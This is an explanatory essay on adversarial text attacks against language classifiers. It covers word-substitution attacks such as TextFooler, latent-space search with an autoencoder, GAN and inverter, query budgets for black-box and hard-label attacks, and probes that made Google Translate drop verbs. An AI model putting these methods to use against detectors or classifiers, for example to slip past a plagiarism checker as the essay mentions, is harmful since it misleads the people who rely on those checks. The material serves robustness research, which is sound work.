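# Searching latent spaces for adversarial text, and the conflict between grammaticality and attack strength

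## What is an adversarial text, and why use a generator?

An adversarial text is one that a person reads correctly and a machine learning model gets wrong. Usually someone makes it on purpose, by taking an ordinary text that the model handles well and changing it until the model's answer flips. It is a kind of adversarial example, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a model err although it looks valid to a human. The model under attack is called the target model, or f. Researchers look for adversarial texts because they expose places where a model and a human reader disagree, and because adding them to the training data sometimes makes the model more robust. A plagiarist might also use one to get past a plagiarism checker.

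*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model classified a review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" as negative, with 78% confidence. The attack replaced every "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The model then classified the review as positive, with 59.8% confidence.

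They also attacked a model for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The premise was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", and the hypothesis was that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The model correctly answered entailment, with 86% confidence. Changing "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis made it answer contradiction, with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels.

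### Three demands

An adversarial text has to fool the target model, be grammatical, and keep its correct label. Without the last requirement, the task is trivial. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" in a review will change a sentiment classifier's prediction to positive, but that prediction will be correct because the review is now positive.

Published attacks break these rules more often than one might expect. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) collected failures from TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. It also turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The target model's prediction switched from positive to negative, which is reasonable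 because the new wording is negative.

Definitions differ on how much of the original an adversarial text must preserve. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, requires the same meaning as well as the same human label. A change that preserves one usually preserves the other, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Some target models produce no label, so the definition has to rely on meaning alone. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that mark the part of an image a written query describes. It requires a grammatical paraphrase that keeps the query's core meaning but makes the marked region less accurate. An adversarial text is valid if people would still give it the label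 or meaning that the attack assumes.

### Why text is harder than images

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint to see. This works because a pixel's brightness is a number, so the attacker can change every pixel slightly at once. But words are discrete, and no word lies a thousandth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". Every change to a sentence is therefore visible, and a single change can reverse the sentence's meaning or, as when "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day", make it describe something else.

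Discreteness also makes the gradient less useful than it is for images, where it gives the direction in which to move each input number so that the target's error grows fastest. Words can't be moved this way, but language models convert each word into a vector, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient there. A step along that gradient nearly always lands between words, so the attacker has to pick a real word nearby. Alzantot and colleagues object that swapping words for their neighbours without regard to syntax produces sentences that look odd to a reader. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that HotFlip and GCG, two methods that choose token swaps by gradient, still tend to produce nonsensical text. Swaps proposed by a masked language model, which fills in blanks in a sentence, gave much more readable text, and the attacks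 still succeeded.

Trying edits blindly is no better, because there are too many and most of them break the grammar or change the meaning. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a twenty-word sentence has about 200,000 possible single-word replacements and 19 billion two-word ones.

### What the attacker can see, and how to score an attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders have only this kind of access to most commercial models, so the black-box setting is the realistic one for them.

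Black-box attacks differ in how much information the target returns. Alzantot and colleagues assumed that it returns a confidence score with each prediction, which lets the attacker tell whether a change helped even when the label has not flipped. In the stricter hard-label setting, the target returns only the label. *PivotAttack* (2026), a recent hard-label method whose targets include the large language models Qwen and Gemma, reports results under a tight budget of 100 queries. By comparison, TextFooler's attacks on BERT, a pretrained language model, used an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

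The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target's output changes as the attacker wants. Jin and colleagues' figures allow a worked case. On 1,000 film-review sentences BERT was right 86.0% of the time before the attack and 11.5% of the time after it. So 860 sentences were there to be flipped, 115 survived, and TextFooler flipped 745:

745 / 860 = 86.6%

Dividing by all 1,000 sentences would give 74.5%, because the target misclassified 140 of them before the attack. Alzantot and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by attacking only texts that the target classifies correctly. Language models sometimes refuse to answer, and *PivotAttack* leaves refusals out of the count. A success rate also depends on the checks that the attack applied to its own output. If the sentence with the sappy motorbike passes those checks, it counts as a success.

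For fluency the usual automatic measure is perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logs are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. If a strange synonym with probability 1/2,048 replaces the third token and, for simplicity, the other probabilities stay the same, the average rises to 4 and the perplexity to 16. Lower perplexity is better, but predictable text is not quite the same as grammatical text. *LBA* (2026), another hard-label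 attack, reports the number of added grammar errors alongside perplexity.

### From a sentence to a vector and back

If words are the obstacle, one way round it is to stop editing words. An autoencoder makes this possible. It is a pair of neural networks: an encoder, which turns a sentence x into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into a sentence. The vector is the sentence's code, c. In the classic design the encoder reads the sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers as it goes, and the final list is the code. The decoder then writes the sentence out again, choosing each word from the code and the words already written. Training adjusts both networks to make the loss

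−log p(x | c), where c = enc(x),

as small as possible, which means making the original sentence as probable as possible given its code.

Autoencoders have become very good at this. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, turned a small language model into an autoencoder that reproduced 97.4% of news documents word for word, at lengths of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. An earlier and much larger system reproduced 13.4% on the same test. The newer autoencoder's code is a block of 256 vectors with 896 numbers each.

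An autoencoder that copies sentences faithfully can still produce ungrammatical text from points between their codes. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used a conventional autoencoder to decode points along a straight line from the code of a sentence about buying groceries to the code of one about horses. One of the results was "horses are to buy any groceries". Training covered only the codes of real sentences, so it did not constrain what the decoder produced elsewhere.

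They used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to fill the gaps. Its encoder gives a sentence a small cloud of codes instead of a single point: it outputs a mean and a spread, training draws a code at random from that cloud, and the decoder has to recover the sentence from the draw. Left to itself the encoder would shrink every cloud back to a point, so the objective includes a penalty:

maximise E[log p(x | c)] − KL( q(c | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

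Here E is an average over draws, q(c | x) is the cloud, N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every dimension), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty packs the clouds together around the origin. The decoder must then write plausible sentences from any point that is reasonably likely under the Gaussian, so one can get a new sentence by decoding a random vector drawn from it. Training is hard to get right for text. In most of Bowman and colleagues' early runs, the penalty dominated training, so every cloud became the same Gaussian and the decoder ignored the code.

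### Generators and critics

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is another way to train a generator. The generator G takes a noise vector z, drawn from a Gaussian, and outputs an imitation of the training data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell imitations from real examples, while the generator learns to produce imitations that the discriminator classifies as real. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the two to a counterfeiter and the police. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between these two networks, not to an attack on a target model, and the shared term often causes confusion.

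The original GAN was hard to train. A discriminator that gets too good rejects every fake with equal certainty, which gives the generator no information about how to improve. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN implicitly minimises, with the earth-mover or Wasserstein distance. If the real and generated distributions are pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least total work, mass times distance, needed to reshape one into the other. In the paper's toy example, the real data lies on one vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at distance θ. The earth-mover distance is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until the lines coincide, when it falls to zero.

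Nobody can compute the cheapest earth-moving plan directly for realistic data, so a network estimates the distance instead. It gives each example a score, and *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that it goes by the name of critic because it does not learn to classify. With D for the critic, the objective is

min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The critic widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated examples, while the generator narrows it. The critic's score may not change faster than its input does (the 1-Lipschitz condition), because otherwise the critic could widen the gap without limit by scaling up all its scores. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this condition by clipping the critic's weights to a small range, though they called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it.

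Text brings back the old difficulty. A generator improves by following the critic's gradient back through its own output, and a chosen word passes no gradient. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, avoid this by holding the contest among codes. Their system, ARAE, trains an autoencoder on real sentences. Its generator turns noise vectors into imitation codes, and its critic compares these with the codes of real sentences. The encoder trains against the critic too, so real and imitation codes drift towards each other. Words appear only at the end, when the decoder writes out a code:

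noise vector z → generator → code c → decoder → sentence

ARAE therefore has two latent spaces, one of codes and one of noise vectors, and an attacker can search either.

### Searching the generator's inputs

A generator trained on real sentences should mostly produce sentences that look real. An attacker can therefore search for adversarial texts by slightly changing the generator's input, the noise vector z, decoding the output into a sentence, and checking whether the target model's answer changes. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) proposed this method for both images and text, with an extra network, the inverter, to find the noise vector that corresponds to a given sentence.

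The search handles the three demands differently. It queries the target to check whether the text fools it, relies on the generator for grammar, and stays close to the original's vector in the hope that a nearby vector decodes to a sentence with the same correct answer. Only the first demand is tested during the search. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that their method assumes small moves stay within the same class, and that it can do no better than the generator it uses. However, the method lets the attacker take small steps in a space of numbers, and it works on black boxes because it needs no gradient from the target.

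Searching a generator's latent space is different from training the generator to attack. In the search, the generator's weights stay fixed and only its input changes, so every new text needs its own search and its own queries. Training changes the weights by rewarding the generator whenever its output fools the target. The trained generator can write an adversarial text in a single pass, but each update also moves it away from what it learned from real sentences, and it loses fluency unless the training objective preserves it. Reinforcement learning can also be used for the search. Zinkovich and colleagues use it to adjust the centre and spread of a cloud of vectors around one query, while the pretrained autoencoder that writes the sentences stays fixed.

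## How does an inverter help find a nearby adversary?

A generator turns a noise vector into a sentence but cannot turn a sentence back into a noise vector. An attacker who starts from "The man is lost in the woods" therefore does not know which noise vector, if any, would produce it, and has no starting point for finding similar sentences. Drawing noise vectors at random until one decodes to a sentence the target model gets wrong would probably yield a sentence that has nothing to do with a man or woods, and someone would have to work out its correct label from scratch.

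Zhao, Dua and Singh, who presented their method at the ICLR conference in 2018, solved this with the inverter, which outputs the noise vector that should reproduce a given example. Write I(x) for the inverter's output, G(z) for what the generator makes of a noise vector z, and f for the target model. The adversary for an example x is then

x* = G(z*), where z* is the z nearest to I(x) such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

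The attacker wants the shortest move in the noise space that changes the target's answer. The length of that move, Δz, replaces the usual measures of how much an attack alters its input, such as the number of changed words.

A toy example in the paper shows why to measure distance in the noise space. The real data lie along a curve, and the target model assigns one label to points below a horizontal line and another to points above it. From a given point x, the shortest path across the line goes straight up, but it ends in empty space where no real data occurs. A search through the noise space moves along the curve instead and crosses the line further away, at a point that could be real. For text, the empty space corresponds to strings of words that nobody would write.

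### The route from sentence to noise and back

For images, the generator's output is the picture itself. Text needs an autoencoder as well, and Zhao, Dua and Singh built theirs on the code for ARAE, the system that trains a generator to imitate sentence codes. Their version has codes of 300 numbers and noise vectors of 100, and a sentence passes through it like this:

sentence x → encoder → code c (300) → inverter → noise vector z′ (100)

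z′ + small perturbation ε → generator → new code (300) → decoder → new sentence → target f

The top line runs once for each sentence under attack, and the bottom line runs once for each attempt. When the target is an entailment classifier, the hypothesis goes through these steps and the premise stays unchanged.

Four losses train the networks, with D standing for the critic:

| Loss | Networks it trains | Purpose |
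|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: −log p(x given c), minimised | Encoder and decoder | The decoder recovers a sentence from its code |
| Score gap: E[D(c)] − E[D(G(z))], maximised | Critic | Real codes score higher than generated ones |
| The same score gap, minimised | Encoder and generator | Real and generated codes become hard to tell apart |
| Inversion loss (below) | Inverter | A code leads back to a suitable noise vector |

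The inverter comes last, once the other networks have finished training. Its loss has two parts:

minimise over I: E‖G(I(c)) − c‖ + E[JSD(z, I(G(z)))]

The term in double bars takes the code c of a real sentence, maps it through the inverter to a noise vector and then through the generator to a new code, and penalises the distance between the two codes. The JSD term takes a random noise vector z, maps it through the generator to a code and then through the inverter back to a noise vector, and penalises any difference between the two vectors.

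The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) part keeps the inverter's outputs close to the Gaussian noise the generator was trained on. If training minimized only the distance between codes, the inverter could use noise vectors far outside the Gaussian, as long as the generator returned the right code. The generator was never trained on such vectors, so a small step away from one could change the output unpredictably. JSD compares distributions, not single vectors. Read literally, this part makes the inverter's outputs as a group resemble Gaussian noise, without forcing each vector back to exactly where it began.

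They trained the whole system on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 premise–hypothesis pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, reports an average of 8.3 tokens per hypothesis and 14.1 per premise, so a typical hypothesis fits within the limit but a typical premise does not. The twenty-word film-review sentences on which Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler would also be too long.

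### Searching outward from the starting point

Once the attacker has z′, the task is to find the nearest point that changes f's answer. A black-box target provides no gradient, so Zhao, Dua and Singh search at random. Their simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, works outward in thin shells:

1. Record the target's answer for the original sentence, and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw 100 random perturbations with lengths between r and r + 0.01.
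3. Add each of them to z′, decode the results, and send the 100 sentences to the target.
4. If any answer differs from the recorded one, return the sentence whose perturbation was shortest. If none does, add 0.01 to r and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first sentence that changes the answer is at a distance of 0.60. To find it, the search has to go through 60 shells and send 6,000 queries, most of them in shells that contain no such sentence.

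Hybrid shrinking search saves queries by looking coarsely first. It samples the whole range from zero to some upper limit. When it finds an adversary, the adversary's distance becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to zero. When it finds none, the lower limit moves up to the middle of the range. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search tries thin shells moving inward, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. Here is an invented run with a starting limit of 1.00, 100 samples per round, and three failures allowed at the end:

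| Round | Distances sampled | Nearest adversary | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.80 | Upper limit becomes 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.64 | Upper limit becomes 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.64 | None | Lower limit becomes 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0.60 | Upper limit becomes 0.60, lower limit returns to 0 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.60 | None | Lower limit becomes 0.30 |
| 6–10 | Upper half of the range each time | None | Range shrinks to less than 0.01 |
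| 11–13 | Three thin shells from 0.60 down to 0.57 | None | Stop and return the adversary at 0.60 |

That is 13 rounds and 1,300 queries, four to five times fewer than before. Zhao, Dua and Singh observed about a fourfold speedup, with similar adversaries. But the saving depends on the distance. The average distances they report for text are between 0.12 and 0.26, which the simple search would cover in 12 to 26 rounds, or 1,200 to 2,600 queries. Many nearby noise vectors decode to the same sentence, so an attacker who stores the target's answers would need fewer queries. The number is still high compared with the 166 queries that TextFooler averaged on film-review sentences.

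### Does the search always succeed?

The simple search stops only when it succeeds, which is the basis for the claim that it always finds an adversary. This is true only if there is one to find. If the target gives the same answer to every sentence the generator can write, the simple search will run forever. The hybrid search will stop, because it has an upper limit, but it will have nothing to return.

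Practical implementations have to stop searching at some point. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolkit of fifteen text attacks, including this one. In the toolkit's source code, the version for SNLI tries ten noise vectors per round, doubles its range after each failed round, and returns nothing if six rounds fail. It also takes much larger steps than the original attack. In the first round it shifts each of 100 coordinates by up to 0.05 in either direction, which makes a perturbation about 0.29 long. This is already further away than the average adversary in the 2018 experiments. By the sixth round the perturbations are about 9 long, nearly the length of a Gaussian noise vector with 100 coordinates (about 10), so an adversary found at that distance need not resemble the original text at all.

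Zeng and colleagues also tested the attack on film reviews, with BERT as the target. It succeeded 41% of the time, against 90% for TextFooler, and its sentences had a similarity score of 0.26 to the originals, against 0.87. These figures don't measure how well latent search works, because the OpenAttack code for film reviews never calls the inverter and never searches. It passes the review through an autoencoder once, with some noise added, and checks whether the output fools the target. The reported average of two queries per review is consistent with this.

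### How far a random search overshoots

Even a successful search returns only the nearest adversary it sampled. A nearer one may exist, so the distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum. In 100 dimensions this bound can be quite loose, because nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the true nearest adversary.

In the simplest case, the boundary in the noise space is flat and lies at distance d from z′. An attacker who moves straight toward it crosses it after travelling d, and one who moves at an angle θ to that line crosses it after d / cos θ. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the distribution of the angle between two random directions. In n dimensions its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(n−2), so for n = 100 almost all angles are close to a right angle. The cosine is then typically about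 0.1 in magnitude, so a random direction that leads toward the boundary typically reaches it after about 10d, and half of all directions lead away from it.

This agrees with a theorem of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. They prove that to change a linear classifier's output on an n-dimensional input, noise in a random direction has to be on the order of √n times as long as a perturbation in the best direction. If an attacker can find the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor drops to about √(n/m), which would be about two for m = 25 and n = 100.

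The iterative search does better than a single random direction because it tries 100 random directions at every step. The figures below are illustrative, calculated from the angle formula for a flat boundary in 100 dimensions, and do not come from Zhao, Dua and Singh.

| Distance from z′ | Chance that one random perturbation crosses the boundary | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|
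| 2d | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3d | 1 in 3,000 | 3% |
| 3.5d | 1 in 530 | 17% |
| 4d | 1 in 170 | 44% |

These chances add up from one shell to the next. If the boundary is 0.1 away and the shells are 0.01 thick, half of all searches succeed by a distance of about 0.35. If the boundary is 1.0 away, the search passes through ten times as many shells on the way, and half succeed by about 3.0. So the search typically ends at three times the distance to the nearest point, or a little more. Drawing more samples is a poor remedy, because an even chance of finding an adversary at 2d in a single round would take about 14 million of them.

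Real boundaries are not flat. The decoder writes whole words, so the noise space is divided into regions that each decode to one sentence, and the target's answer can change only where two regions meet. The overshoot could therefore be smaller or larger than threefold. It also depends on how many directions lead to an error. A random search will find an error sooner when errors lie in many directions, so two targets whose nearest adversaries are equally close can get different scores.

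### Starting in the wrong place

All of this assumes that z′ represents the original sentence. An attacker can check by decoding z′ without any perturbation and seeing whether the original comes back word for word. If "The man is lost in the woods" comes back as, say, "The man is sitting in a park", the search will explore the area around the wrong sentence.

A bad inversion can also distort the measured distance. The search compares every answer with the target's answer for the original sentence, not for the inverted one. If the inverted sentence about the park already gets a different answer, the first shell will contain an adversary and the search will report a distance of less than 0.01. The target will then look extremely fragile because of the inverter's error. Averages of Δz mix the target's fragility with the inverter's errors unless someone removes the sentences that the inverter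 fails to reproduce.

Some failures are unavoidable for a given system. The OpenAttack version for SNLI keeps only the first ten tokens of a hypothesis, including a start marker, so a longer sentence loses its ending before it reaches the encoder. The generator is also limited because it turns 100 numbers into 300. Its outputs can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface inside the 300-dimensional space of codes, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. Training pushes the codes of real sentences towards that surface, but no noise vector exactly reproduces a code that lies off it.

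Zhao, Dua and Singh recognised that the accuracy of the inverter matters for searching the right neighbourhood, and they suggested a remedy. The attacker treats the inverter's output as a first guess and adjusts it, with the generator's weights fixed, so that the generator's output moves closer to the original:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − c‖, starting from z = z′

This requires no queries to the target, because it uses only the attacker's own networks. They found that it can improve the adversaries, and left further work on it for later.

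People who edit photographs with GANs use the same two-step approach. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes an early hybrid method in which an encoder predicts the noise vector for a photo and an optimiser then starts from that prediction. The encoder is fast and the optimiser is precise, and *Image Inversion* (2025) reports that the field is moving towards combining them.

Fine-tuning the vector can't help if no vector makes the generator reproduce the input. For images, *GAN Inversion* describes pivotal tuning, which keeps the vector and slightly adjusts the generator until it reproduces the photo. The survey also covers a method that requires the inverted vector to remain useful for editing as well as faithful to the input, since neither guarantees the other. An attacker who fine-tunes only on the distance between codes runs the same risk with text. That objective omits the JSD part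 of the inverter's loss, so z may drift to a point that reproduces the sentence perfectly but has neighbours that decode to gibberish.

### Distances for three classifiers

The main experiment on text compared three entailment classifiers. One averages the word embeddings of each sentence and puts a single layer on top. Another uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. The third, TreeLSTM, also uses the sentence's grammatical structure, and was among the best systems for the task at the time. Zhao, Dua and Singh ran the hybrid search on 1,260 test sentences against each of them:

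| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean Δz | Share of sentences for which its adversary was furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.04% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The search had to go further when the classifier was more accurate. They concluded that the distance could be used to compare black-box models even without labelled data, because the search only requires checking whether the target's answer has changed. Three classifiers are weak evidence of a trend, and the first two differ by only 0.02. The evidence from images is broader, because they trained 80 small networks on handwritten digits and again found that accuracy and average distance rose together.

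All three distances are tiny relative to the noise space. If the inverted vectors are spread out like the Gaussian, their length is about 10, so a move of 0.26 is less than 3% of that. A move that small can still replace words. The published perturbations of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant". Both are grammatical, but only the first is a modest change.

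### What readers thought

In a pilot study, Zhao, Dua and Singh took 20 premise–hypothesis pairs and showed people the adversarial hypotheses found against the LSTM and against the TreeLSTM. They received four responses to each question:

| Share of favourable responses | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality of the new hypothesis | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Closeness to the old hypothesis | 0.81 | 0.58 |

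Adversaries against the stronger classifier did worse on both grammar and similarity, an early sign of the conflict between attack strength and sentence quality. With four responses for each of 20 pairs, there were 80 judgements per classifier on each measure. The reported shares match 69 favourable judgements on grammar for the weaker classifier and 62 for the stronger, and 65 and 46 on similarity. The difference of seven on grammar could easily be chance, while the difference of 19 on similarity is harder to dismiss. However, judgements about the same 20 pairs are not independent, so 80 overstates the amount of evidence.

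The study also didn't have people rate a word-substitution attack or ordinary human sentences for comparison with the adversarial text. For handwritten digits, people did compare the adversaries with those of a standard gradient attack, and they found the latent search's changes more natural 78% of the time. Without a score for SNLI's own hypotheses, the text's grammaticality score of 0.78 is hard to interpret. Raters also didn't judge whether the adversarial hypothesis kept its original label, which determines whether it is an adversary at all.

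### Probing Google Translate

A translation system doesn't output a label, so for this task Zhao, Dua and Singh replaced the test f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) with a probing function, which is any yes-or-no check on the translation. They kept the generator and inverter from the entailment experiments and ran the search against Google Translate's English-to-German system as of 15 October 2017.

One probe checked whether the German translation contained "stehen" (to stand). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated using "stehen". The translation was correct, but the search had changed the meaning of the English sentence. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledged this and suggested that such examples might help people learning German.

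Another probe tested for real mistakes. It passed only if the English sentence contained two particular verbs and the German translation omitted one. From "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating". Google translated the end as "Wohnzimmeressen", a made-up compound meaning roughly "living-room meal", so the German no longer said that anyone was eating. Similarly, "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" became "Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit", or "She is cooking for a wedding".

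The dropped verbs are more convincing than most of the entailment examples because anyone who reads both languages can see that the translation is wrong, whether or not the new sentence keeps the meaning of the old one. The paper infers that Google often dropped English words used as gerunds. A few hand-picked cases can show that this happened, but not how often, and several of the English sentences are odd enough to trouble a human translator ("A man walking down a street playing"). The system tested is also nine years old.

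### Is the target model really wrong?

In one entailment example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the original hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The correct label is neutral, since a man among trees may or may not be lost. The search produced a different hypothesis for each classifier.

Against the LSTM, it found "The man is crying in the woods", which the classifier wrongly labelled a contradiction. A man can cry as he walks among trees, so the correct label is still neutral even though the sentence's meaning has changed.

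The attack found "The man is lost at the woods" for the embedding classifier. The preposition is wrong, but the meaning survives. The paper lists the classifier's answer as changing from contradiction to neutral, which is strange because neutral is correct. Either the paper reversed the two labels or the attack corrected the classifier's mistake.

The TreeLSTM's adversary was "The man is lost in a bed", and here too the classifier switched from neutral to contradiction. That switch was probably correct, given how SNLI's labels were defined. Bowman and colleagues showed each writer the caption of a photo and asked for another caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Their example of a false caption for two dogs running through a field was that the pets were sitting on a couch, because dogs can't run and sit at once. Similarly,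 a man who is walking among large trees is not in a bed, so most annotators would probably choose contradiction. If so, the edit changed the sentence's correct label, and the TreeLSTM didn't make an error.

The border between these labels is unclear. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label the same pairs, all five agreed on only 58% of them, and agreement was lowest for neutral. A search for the smallest change from neutral to contradiction will tend to find sentences on which people disagree.

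Zhao, Dua and Singh assume only that small perturbations keep the class, and they acknowledge that large ones sometimes don't. They note that gradient attacks on images have the same problem, since enough noise can make a picture of one digit look like another. They add that the classifiers whose adversarial inputs changed class were the ones that took much larger perturbations to fool, so the distance is still useful for evaluating classifiers.

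That is a fair defence of using the distance to rank classifiers, since a model that changes its answer only when the correct answer changes deserves its high score. But the defence doesn't apply to the individual sentences. Adding "The man is lost in a bed" to the training data with its old label, neutral, would teach the classifier a mistake.

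## Why does the search need a smooth latent space?

The latent search assumes that a short step from the starting vector leads to a fluent sentence close to the original. If this is false, the search will still return a result that looks like a success. Suppose the points around "The man is lost in the woods" decoded to unrelated hypotheses, and the target gave each of its three labels to a third of them. Two-thirds of these hypotheses would change the target's answer, so the search would stop almost as soon as it left the original sentence. The sentence it returned would be very close to the original in latent space, but the target may well have labelled it correctly.

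A latent space that meets the assumption is smooth, which means that nearby points decode to fluent sentences that resemble each other.

### Text changes in jumps

The decoder's probabilities change gradually across the latent space, but its sentences can't be "smooth" in the usual mathematical sense, because no sentence lies halfway between two others. At some point the decoder might give "walking" a probability of 51% as the next word and "running" 49%. A tiny step can reverse their order, and a decoder that always picks the most likely word will then write a different sentence. Later words may change too, since each depends on the words before it. Elsewhere a much longer step leaves the sentence unchanged. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues decoded points along a line between two random vectors in ARAE, several points in a row gave "A man is passing on a bridge with the girl", and then the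 sentence changed to mention dogs instead of the girl.

The latent space is divided into regions that each decode to one sentence, and it is smooth if neighbouring regions decode to similar sentences. The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Bowman and colleagues comes fairly close to this. One path through its latent space starts at "he was silent for a long moment". The next sentence only drops the word "long", later ones describe a brief quiet and then darkness and cold, and the path ends at "it was my turn". The first and last sentences have little in common, but every sentence is grammatical and most resemble the one before.

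Fluency and resemblance are separate properties, and an autoencoder can have one without the other. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* by interpolating between pictures of a single line. Ideally, the line would rotate steadily from the first angle to the second, by the shorter way round. A VAE drew realistic lines throughout, but their angles did not change steadily. An autoencoder that randomly switched off parts of its code during training tended to repeat the first picture and then jump to the last. A text attack needs both properties, because fluency alone would give it readable sentences about something else.

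### When moving the code does nothing

*Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) explains that the VAE's paths are smooth because a penalty packs its codes together. The same penalty can also leave the code with no information about the sentence, a failure called posterior collapse, which spoiled most of Bowman and colleagues' early runs. The decoder is a language model, and during training it predicts each word from the true earlier words, which are often enough without the code. The penalty also discourages using the code, because the encoder can pass on information only by making a sentence's cloud differ from the standard Gaussian. Random draws from the cloud make the code noisy as well, so early in training the decoder learns to do without it. After that, hardly any gradient flows back to the encoder, and nothing pushes the model to use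 the code again.

In a fully collapsed model, the encoder gives every sentence the same distribution over codes, the KL penalty is zero, and p(x | c) is the same for every code c. A decoder that always picks the most likely word will then write the same sentence wherever the attacker moves, so the target's answer will never change. This space is as smooth as possible in the narrow sense that small steps have small effects.

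Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. One starts the penalty's weight at zero and raises it slowly to one, so that the encoder puts information in the code before the penalty takes full effect. The other, word dropout, hides some of the earlier words from the decoder during training, which makes the code more useful. Even so, the penalty was only about 2 nats per sentence on newspaper text. The penalty is an upper limit on the average information in the code, and 2 nats is enough to pick one of about seven equally likely options (e² ≈ 7.4). Hiding all the earlier words raised the penalty to 15 nats, but a decoder trained that way on novels wrote "i i hear some of of of".

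This is an early form of the conflict between control and grammar. A nearly empty code leaves the writing to the language model, which is good at it, but gives the attacker little to change. Fuller codes led to worse grammar in these experiments. Word dropout did not fully solve the problem. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, tested how well such a VAE could reproduce its input. Its best score was 12.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases.

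### How ARAE shapes its codes

Zhao, Kim and colleagues also trained a VAE and found that it ignored its code. Their ARAE gives each sentence a single code instead of a cloud, and compares the codes as a group with a reference distribution, the prior:

minimise −log p(x | c) + λ · W(codes of real sentences, prior)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, W is the Wasserstein distance, and λ is its weight. Because W applies to the codes as a group, individual codes can differ from one another as much as the decoder needs.

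With a standard Gaussian, the obvious choice of prior, the model kept producing the same samples. Zhao, Kim and colleagues measured this by reverse perplexity, training a language model on the generated sentences and testing it on real ones. A language model trained on real sentences scored 27.4, while one trained on sentences generated with the fixed Gaussian prior scored 980. ARAE therefore learns its prior, which is the distribution of the generator's outputs, and this lowered the score to 82.2.

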